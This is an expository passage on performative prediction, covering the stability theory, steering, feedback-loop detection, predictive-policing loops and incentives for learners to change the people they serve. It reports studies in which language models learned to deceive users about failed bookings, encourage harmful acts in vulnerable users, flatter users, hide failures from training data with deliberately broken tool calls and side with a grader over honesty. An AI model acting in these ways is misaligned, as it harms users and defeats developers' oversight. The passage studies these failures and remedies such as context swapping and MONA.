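The population must not react too strongly. The paper compares populations by the earth mover's distance, $W_1$. This is the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

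$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

In the coin example, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 changes the outcome in 2% of cases, each by a distance of 1. The two populations are therefore 0.02 apart, and the sensitivity is 0.2.

The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, which means that its graph against $\theta$ is a bowl with a curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere. It must also be $\beta$-smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the model or in the case. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and after $k$ rounds of retraining from any starting point $\theta_0$,

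$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The proof bounds the distance between two models after one round of retraining. If the models start $\Delta$ apart, their populations are at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ apart, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. When the average loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, changing its slope by $s$ moves its lowest point by at most $s/\gamma$. The two retrained models are therefore at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\Delta$ apart. If the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round shrinks the distance, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2 and each round removes 80% of the remaining distance.

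Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$. This loss is linear in $\theta$, so it is not strongly convex. When the outcome is positive, the best model is −1, which makes the outcome negative, and then the best model is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, unless it starts at exactly zero. In ordinary learning, strong convexity usually just makes training faster, but here retraining may not converge without it.

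In another example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the model's prediction reaches one half. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is one half, even though it is always wrong by one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on a cut-off. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some figure, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets help.

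Most developers improve a model through many small corrections instead of finding the exact best one before each deployment, and they must decide how often to release the result. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that $\gamma/\beta$ is also the exact threshold beyond which gradient descent, the standard method of making small corrections, may fail to converge. In the paper's experiments, releasing the model after every example generally worked better when the population reacted weakly, while waiting for many examples was generally better when it reacted strongly.

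Their running example is a partly self-defeating prediction. A route usually takes 30 minutes, say, and rain adds 10. If an app predicts a longer trip, fewer people drive, and each minute predicted above 30 shortens the actual trip by a quarter of a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 40 minutes would then lead to a trip of 37.5 minutes, while a forecast of 38 would be exactly right. The 38-minute forecast is stable and optimal because its error is zero.

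### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart the two kinds of model can be. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the case, and is $\gamma$-strongly convex, then every stable model and every optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\lVert\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\rVert \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

With $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the coin has $L_z = 2$, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is about 0.083. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to get close to the optimum when the population hardly reacts.

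The bound is much less reassuring when the population reacts more strongly. *Performative Prediction*'s sequel, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), shows that when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

A shop chooses how heavily to promote a product, from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 1$. Promotion costs $\theta^2/2$ and brings in $\theta z$, where $z$ is the customers' interest. Interest depends on promotion, with $z = 0.75\theta$. The loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the sensitivity is 0.75, and the convergence theorem applies. If the shop takes its customers' interest as given, it does best by setting $\theta = z$. Starting from full promotion, it cuts back to 0.75, then to 0.5625, and so on toward zero. Profit falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08, and also approaches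 zero.

Once customers have responded, the shop's profit is $0.25\theta^2$, so no promotion is the worst choice available. Yet the shop's figures support the cut at every step, and at the end they show no customer interest in the product, which makes promotion look pointless. The distance bound doesn't rule out this outcome, because it equals 1.5 and the whole range is only 1 wide.

### Learning a population and steering it

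A model can achieve a low performative risk by fitting the current population well, or by moving people into a population that is easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, and write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the loss of a new model $\theta$ on the population that $\phi$ produced. Then

$$PR(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

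The first term measures learning, and the bracket measures the effect of steering. If the coin's stable model is in use, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944 on the existing population, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimal model changes the population, which lowers that model's loss by 0.0111. Ordinary retraining would not select the optimal model because it compares models only on the existing population.

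How much anyone can gain by steering depends on their influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\, d(z_i, z_i^f)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $f$ is any action the firm could take, $z_i$ is user $i$'s current data, and $z_i^f$ is what those data would be if the firm took action $f$. The investigator chooses the distance measure $d$. For instance, someone worried about radical videos could measure the change in minutes each viewer spends on them. The definition doesn't require knowing what the firm wants.

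The paper proves that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a performative risk at most $4L_zP$ above the optimum. A firm with almost no performative power therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering, but a powerful firm might gain a lot. In the paper's example, a video platform could reward creators for consistency, which makes their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive material to viewers.

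In a simple market model, a firm's power is limited by how much more its service is worth to people than their next-best option, since nobody will give up more than that to adapt. Personalising decisions increases this power. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms that share a population and a goal. As the number of firms grows and each one's influence shrinks, the symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point. If the same firms collude, they can steer the population together and choose the optimal point, as a monopoly would. Competition therefore weakens steering, though a stable point can be a poor outcome, as it was for the shop.

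Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power with a browser extension that ran randomised experiments on the order of search results. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently ranking a top result lower distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. They then consider a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for second place and cautiously use the smaller figure for both positions, which means Google can influence about 30% of the traffic ($0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66$).

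A firm that wants to steer deliberately must find out how people would respond to models it has not deployed. It can run randomised trials, and it does not have to test every model. Suppose the firm is using the coin's stable model and considering $\theta = 0.9$. On existing data, the candidate has a loss of 0.61. Deploying it would shift the population by at most $0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.13$, and the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of shift, so its performative risk must be at least $0.61 - 2 \times 0.13 = 0.35$. The firm can reject it without exposing anyone to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search algorithm that uses such bounds, but the firm needs to know the sensitivity of its population, or at least a safe upper limit.

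### People who adapt on purpose

The lender whose applicants all started wearing Oxford shoes faced strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory. The distribution map replaces each person's original features $x$ with the features $x'$ that give the greatest benefit after subtracting the cost of changing, and leaves the label $y$ unchanged.

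In their credit-scoring simulation, applicants want a low predicted risk of default, $\theta \cdot x$, but changing their features from $x$ to $x'$ lowers their utility by $\lVert x' - x\rVert^2/(2\varepsilon)$. The applicants' best response is $x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$, so everyone shifts each changeable feature, such as the number of credit lines, in proportion to the weight the bank gives it. The performatively optimal model is then a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the bank moves first and takes into account how applicants will respond.

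Keeping the label fixed means treating all adaptation as gaming. This fits the shoe example. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. Treating this as pure gaming is less convincing, because the child might read the books and become more likely to succeed.

Assuming that applicants are perfectly rational also causes problems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under the standard version of this assumption, stable points cease to exist if even a small fraction of people do not act strategically. The rules that are optimal under this version also impose the greatest social burden, a measure of how much effort or money people who deserve a "yes" must spend to get one. Low performative risk is good for whoever chose the loss, but not necessarily for the people the model classifies.

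### Populations with memory

A loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history, so the population next month depends on its present state as well as on the new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to such cases. In one version, a share $\alpha$ of the population responds to the current model in each period and the rest stays as it was:

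$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

If half of the coin's population responds in each round, retraining gives the values 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.2392, and still ends at 0.25. Memory slows it down, since each round removes 40% of the remaining distance instead of 80%. A developer who watched only the first few rounds would underestimate the total effect.

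Brown and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to an equilibrium near an optimal classifier. They also study groups that learn about a new classifier at different speeds, which matters if richer applicants find out the bank's criteria first. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) covers a different kind of memory, in which the population is a mixture of groups that never change internally, but the size of each group depends on how accurately past models predicted its members.

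### Stability without conditions on the population

Until recently, guarantees of stability required a population that reacted weakly and smoothly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when the reaction is stronger than the threshold $\gamma/\beta$, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models.

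Their result uses the idea of regret from online learning, where an algorithm picks a model in each round and then sees a case. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case. This guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the deployed model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the developer picks at random from the models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ after $T$ rounds, the resulting mixture is stable to within $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$, on average over the cases drawn. This holds for every distribution map, including discontinuous ones. For gradient descent on convex losses, the error shrinks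 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

For the population that jumped at one half, retraining on only the latest data made the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the developer instead trains on the whole history, starting from a prediction of at least one half, the next predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half, which is also the optimum. But in general, a stable mixture need not be optimal.

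Farina and Perdomo see this as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is right about one kind of runaway, in which developers keep replacing the model because they keep finding one that does better on new data. But the theorem does not restrict how the population changes. The version for populations with memory allows each population to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. People could change beyond recognition, and the sequence of models would still count as stable as long as no fixed model would have done noticeably better, on average, on the cases that arose along the way.

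### Detecting a shift that the model caused

None of these results helps a developer who doesn't know that the model is changing its own population. Gower-Winter and colleagues' detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and then swaps them. They compared it with two ordinary drift detectors on simulated data. One of the two, DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rises, missed the self-induced shift in every scenario they tried because the feedback sometimes lowered the error. Such a detector would miss the coin's optimal model for the same reason.

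The other, ADWIN, reliably detected all but the weakest shifts caused by the deployed model, but its alarms don't identify the cause. The swapping method can identify it if outside changes don't happen faster than the swaps. On real loan and water-quality data with artificial feedback added, the swapping method caught nearly every feedback loop except the weakest. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

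Once a model reaches a stable point, the population stops changing and there is no drift left to detect. A developer who starts checking for drift only then will find steady data and an accurate model, and may conclude that the model never had any effect.

A developer can also treat each past prediction as an extra feature and learn how outcomes depend on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this can recover the prediction's true effect if, for example, the old model included suitable randomness. Recovery is not guaranteed if the old model's predictions were a continuous, deterministic function of the features. People with the same features then always got the same prediction, so the developer cannot use the data to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction.

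### Stable at the wrong concept

Every quantity in the theory depends on comparing predictions with the new population's labels. If those labels go wrong along with the cases, the loss won't reflect the error.

In the care home example, the assistant has now coaxed 400 unwell residents into smiling. The doctor has left, and staff copy the system's verdicts into the records, so every smiling resident is recorded as "well" and every other resident as "unwell". The rule "smiling means well" then has zero loss. No model can do better, so the rule is both performatively stable and performatively optimal. By the doctor's standard, it is wrong about 500 of the 1,000 residents, including 450 unwell people it classifies as "well". An error-based drift detector would miss these mistakes because the error measured against the records is zero.

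Proving that a stable model is also optimal would therefore not show whether it has kept the intended concept. Showing that would require labels from a source the system does not influence, or some other fixed reference, but the theory takes its labels from the distribution map. The theory also assumes that the developer has already chosen which loss to minimise. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that the standard formulation fixes the loss "once and for all".

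Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the theory also does not adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a "looping effect", in which classifying people creates and changes social categories in a continuing cycle. They accept in their survey that this happens in machine learning too. If staff at a care home call more residents "well" than they used to, the residents may have changed, or the staff may have changed what they mean by "well". A distribution map represents both changes in the same way, as a different mix of features and labels.

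## When changing the population raises the score

Ordinary retraining never selected the coin's optimal model, because it doesn't reward a model for changing the population. Some learning methods do, and a system trained with one of them may learn to change people because doing so raises its score.

An optimizer can therefore cause a shift without having an incentive to cause it. The lender caused all its applicants to buy Oxford shoes, and this hurt the lender by making its model less accurate. The care home's assistant did have an incentive, because its score rose with every smile it coaxed.

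### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose developers score a news feed on how well it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so there is an incentive to drive the difficult ones away, which would raise the score. If the feed learns only from the error on each prediction, its later effect on readership plays no part in training, and the incentive stays hidden. If the developers also run several feeds for a while and keep the most accurate, they may reveal the incentive. Even then, the feed might not try to drive those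 readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles would do so. The performance measure is the same in all these cases. Krueger and colleagues write that such a measure specifies only the ends, and the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means.

Sometimes people want a system to act on an incentive to change its population, as with the collision alarm. Suppose it warns of 100 crashes and drivers brake in time to avoid 90. If its developers score it on accuracy, those 90 warnings count as errors, and it could raise its score by warning drivers too late to react. If they score it on how few crashes happen, it raises its score by changing what drivers do, which is its purpose. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They usually prefer removing the incentive,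 because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which algorithms reveal such incentives. The tests were so simple that any learner would probably pursue an incentive once it was revealed.

In the supervised test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from normal distributions with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both distributions have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both numbers gives an expected loss of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the loss on the second, so the total falls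 to about 1.25. A program fails the test if it learns to do this.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whenever the agent defects, it gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. It therefore averages −1/2 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The designers told the agent to maximise only its present reward, so defecting is correct, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice now that makes later conditions more favourable.

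Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learned only from its present loss or reward, calculated as before. Yet the learners often failed the tests when the population was large, and a large population is more likely to contain an outlier that makes the sacrifice and scores well. Failures were also more common with short intervals, which give selection more chances to act.

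One reason is that the outer loop, the process that selects among learners, can cover a longer period than the learning inside it. If it scores agents after ten rounds, the agents that have cooperated enter the last round in a better position. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

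Population-based training produced some cooperation even with an interval of one round. Krueger and colleagues imagine five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over another agent. The copy earns 1/2 in its first round because it replaces an agent that had just cooperated, while the original defector drops to −1/2. From the third round on, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators still earn 0, so selection replaces defectors with cooperators. Selection doesn't take future rewards into account, but an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, which tends to raise its current reward.

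The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. If the previous action were equally likely to be either, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so its estimate for defecting comes mostly from rounds after a defection, where defecting earns −1/2, and its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds where cooperating earns 0. In three of the five runs in the main experiment, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed. These failures also depended on a special start, in which the agent had one invented record of defecting and losing half a point, and its previous action was set to cooperation. Without this start, the agent always learned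 to defect. Q-learning can fail the test, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to fail often.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, readers of the current type become more interested in that topic, and the more the article interests them, the more likely their type is to return. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so every recommender causes both concept shift and covariate shift. They tested whether population-based training increases these shifts.

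Over 20 runs, accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but readership and interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the readership usually consisted of a single type of reader. Since an accurate recommender might cause more shift for that reason alone, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more shift than the others, while at low accuracy they caused less. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

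The 60% figure applies only to this simulation, which its designers call extremely crude, and the overall result held only when readership changed faster than interests. The pattern is still worrying, because a developer who tests a weak recommender and finds no extra shift learns little about whether a stronger version would cause one.

### Context swapping

The remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose, context swapping, stops a learner from collecting the benefits of a shift it has caused. It works as follows:

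1. Run several learners and an equal number of copies of the environment.
2. Let each learner act in one copy for a round and collect its reward there.
3. Move every learner on to the next copy, in a fixed rotation.
4. Score the learners and replace the worst ones as before.

An agent that cooperates in the first copy gives up half a point. The next agent there earns one point more than it otherwise would, while the first agent has moved to a copy it did nothing to improve. Cooperation now helps a rival, so selection removes it. If there are more copies than rounds between selections, no agent returns to a copy in time to benefit.

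In both small tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen with ordinary learning. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

Swapping did not work in the news simulation. It made no significant difference to the amount of shift with population-based training, and mainly made learning harder without it. The copies of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the last action taken, so an agent can play the same way in all of them. But the copies of the news environment start with the same readers and then drift apart, so a recommender that suits one readership may not suit the next.

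Real platforms would face the same problem. They would also violate context swapping's assumption that the copies do not affect each other, because readers in different groups talk and share articles. The method relies on comparing learners with their rivals, so a company that judged all its models by their combined results would bring the incentive back.

### Learning from users' approval

A chatbot can raise its score by changing the people who rate it, or by finding the ones whose approval is easy to win. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Problematic behaviour increased in all four of their settings, often within a few rounds of training. A booking assistant learned to claim success when the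 booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement, and a chatbot that discussed politics learned to agree with extreme views.

The remaining setting is the closest to self-induced shift. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the later conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which led more users to try it. Williams and colleagues admit this setup is unrealistic. In the other settings, the model exploited weaknesses that users already had.

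A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses even when few users have them. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2%, and the model learned to recognise them from the background information it received. It encouraged harmful behaviour only in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A model that can distinguish the two groups scores best by treating them differently, so the incentive remains when vulnerable users are rare, but the behaviour is harder to find. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original.

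Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of their trips.

This work shows what training can find when exploitable ratings exist, but not how common such ratings are among real users. Companies' experience gives some indication. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users had given to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live trial, the most strongly trained version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice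 as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. It had learned to bring conversations to the point where people tend to give hearts. Its tone had also become warmer, so some of the extra hearts may reflect replies that people really preferred.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company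 released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, these accounts do not establish how much the ratings contributed. They also do not establish whether the model changed its users.

A model can also change which cases its developers count. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls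 as bad results. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who notice when their work isn't done. That is plausible for code but less reassuring for therapy, where the people a chatbot misleads may be the ones who rate it most highly.

### Models that side with the grader

Developers can correct such behaviour when they see it. But a model that pursues its grader's approval may behave exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They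 trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run without safety training. These are the shares of trials in which the model broke its promise:

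| Version of o3 | Believed the grader wants the task finished | Believed the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A similar trend appeared in coding style, where there is no right answer. Across 14 tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

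The study measured whether models follow a grader's wishes, and did not test whether they try to change the grader. But a model that pursues a grader's verdict has an incentive to influence whatever produces that verdict, including people's standards if people do the grading.

### Short-sighted learners

When a system causes a shift, any improvement in its score comes later, so a learner that values only its present reward has no incentive to cause one. This makes short-sightedness an attractive remedy, but a short-sighted system is not much use for long tasks. The length of a system's planning horizon also matters in models of changing preferences.

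Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get around this by leaving the foresight to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions for their present reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA chooses the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without observing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer beforehand.

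In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them, so it helped set the standard for its own work. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and passed them with poor code. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary. The designers had made nationality perfectly predict the right decision. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, but the MONA agent did not.

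MONA does not help when a single action can game the reward. The therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use needed only one message to do this. A MONA agent also still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of its current action, so an overseer who is easily flattered can still be manipulated.

The overseer's approval must also not depend on the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing approval with a trial run, in which a frozen model made the loan decision and the result determined the reward. The first model then learned to pass the nationality to the frozen one. The drawback of keeping approval separate from results is that an agent cannot learn an excellent plan if no overseer can see its merits in advance. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and that it would become useful for systems that people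 can no longer reliably evaluate.

A short-sighted objective also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent had instructions to ignore the future, but selection among agents still produced cooperation. A company that compares candidate models in user trials and releases the most popular one is running a similar outer loop, even if each model is trained to optimize only its next reply. If the trials last for weeks, the company may select a model that gradually makes its users easier to please.

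A model may also learn to want something other than what its training rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking and treats the first as insufficient to produce the second. A model with long-term goals might behave well in each short episode because it expects to gain from this later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* points out that developers may also use short episodes specifically to train models to pursue long-term goals, since such models are useful.

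Making a system completely short-sighted would also remove incentives that people want it to have. A care-home assistant that optimized only for today's reward would have no incentive to begin a treatment that takes a month to work, unless an overseer approved each step. Path-specific objectives, a narrower remedy, let an agent plan ahead but exclude any benefit it gains through particular routes, such as changing what people want.

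## Feedback loops measured in working systems

A learner with no incentive to change its population can still degrade the examples it learns from, either because its outputs determine which cases people record or because the outputs themselves become cases. Researchers have studied such loops in police software, recommenders and language models. The evidence for policing consists of proofs and simulations. The evidence for recommenders and language models also includes experiments with real users and real training runs, though few of these experiments trace a complete loop.

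### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where officers should go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model it as an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime in district A or district B. Each day, the police department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends its only officer to that district. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the department adds a ball for the district. When the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the chance that a day adds a ball for A is

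$$\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\,\lambda_A$$

The fraction is the chance that the officer looks in A. It causes the problem because it makes new records depend on old records as well as on crime.

Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the balls then tends to 100%, so eventually nobody patrols A. The drift is easier to follow in a simplified version where the department divides 1,000 patrols each round in proportion to the previous round's records, ignoring older ones.

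| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 524 in every round. B gets exactly that number in the second round. The third round moves away from it, even though every record is true and the crime rates never change, because B's extra patrols produce extra records.

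How fast this happens depends on how long the department keeps its records. In the original urn, where no ball is ever removed, a start of 100 balls for each district would typically have to grow to about 14,000 balls in total before B's share reached 60%. With rates this close, the urn approaches the theorem's limit very slowly. Real software tends to use a shorter span of records. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program, with a training window of 180 days. If the two rates are equal, the original urn settles at a random split, and every split is equally likely if it starts with one ball for each district.

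"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" runs a more realistic test of its urn model with police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and the area with the second most had 379 and 2.82. In proportion to the daily rates, the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the model counted only crimes that officers found, that area got all of them. Crimes that residents report do not depend on where officers go, and giving these equal weight lowers the share to about 60% by the paper's formula. The formula makes the optimistic assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Over 300 simulated years, the allocations from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the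 right figure.

The department can correct for this by giving less weight to records from districts it was more likely to patrol. Before adding a ball for a new record, it draws a second ball and discards the record if that ball is from the same district. In round 25 of the table, this discards 90.8% of B's records and 9.2% of A's. About 9.2 records from B and 8.4 from A remain, a ratio of 1.1 to 1, which is the ratio of the crime rates. With this filter on its inputs, the simulated PredPol fluctuated around the correct allocation. Survey statisticians get the same correction without discarding anything, by weighting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

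In this loop only the sample changed, and the learned estimate changed with it, while the crimes and their labels stayed the same. The correction works for that reason. It assumes that an officer in B finds and records crime just as an officer in A would. If officers in a heavily patrolled district start writing up things they would ignore elsewhere, the labels change too, and discounting for patrol frequency can't correct them. Nor can it correct the estimate for a district that gets no patrols at all.

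### Recommenders in simulation and in the field

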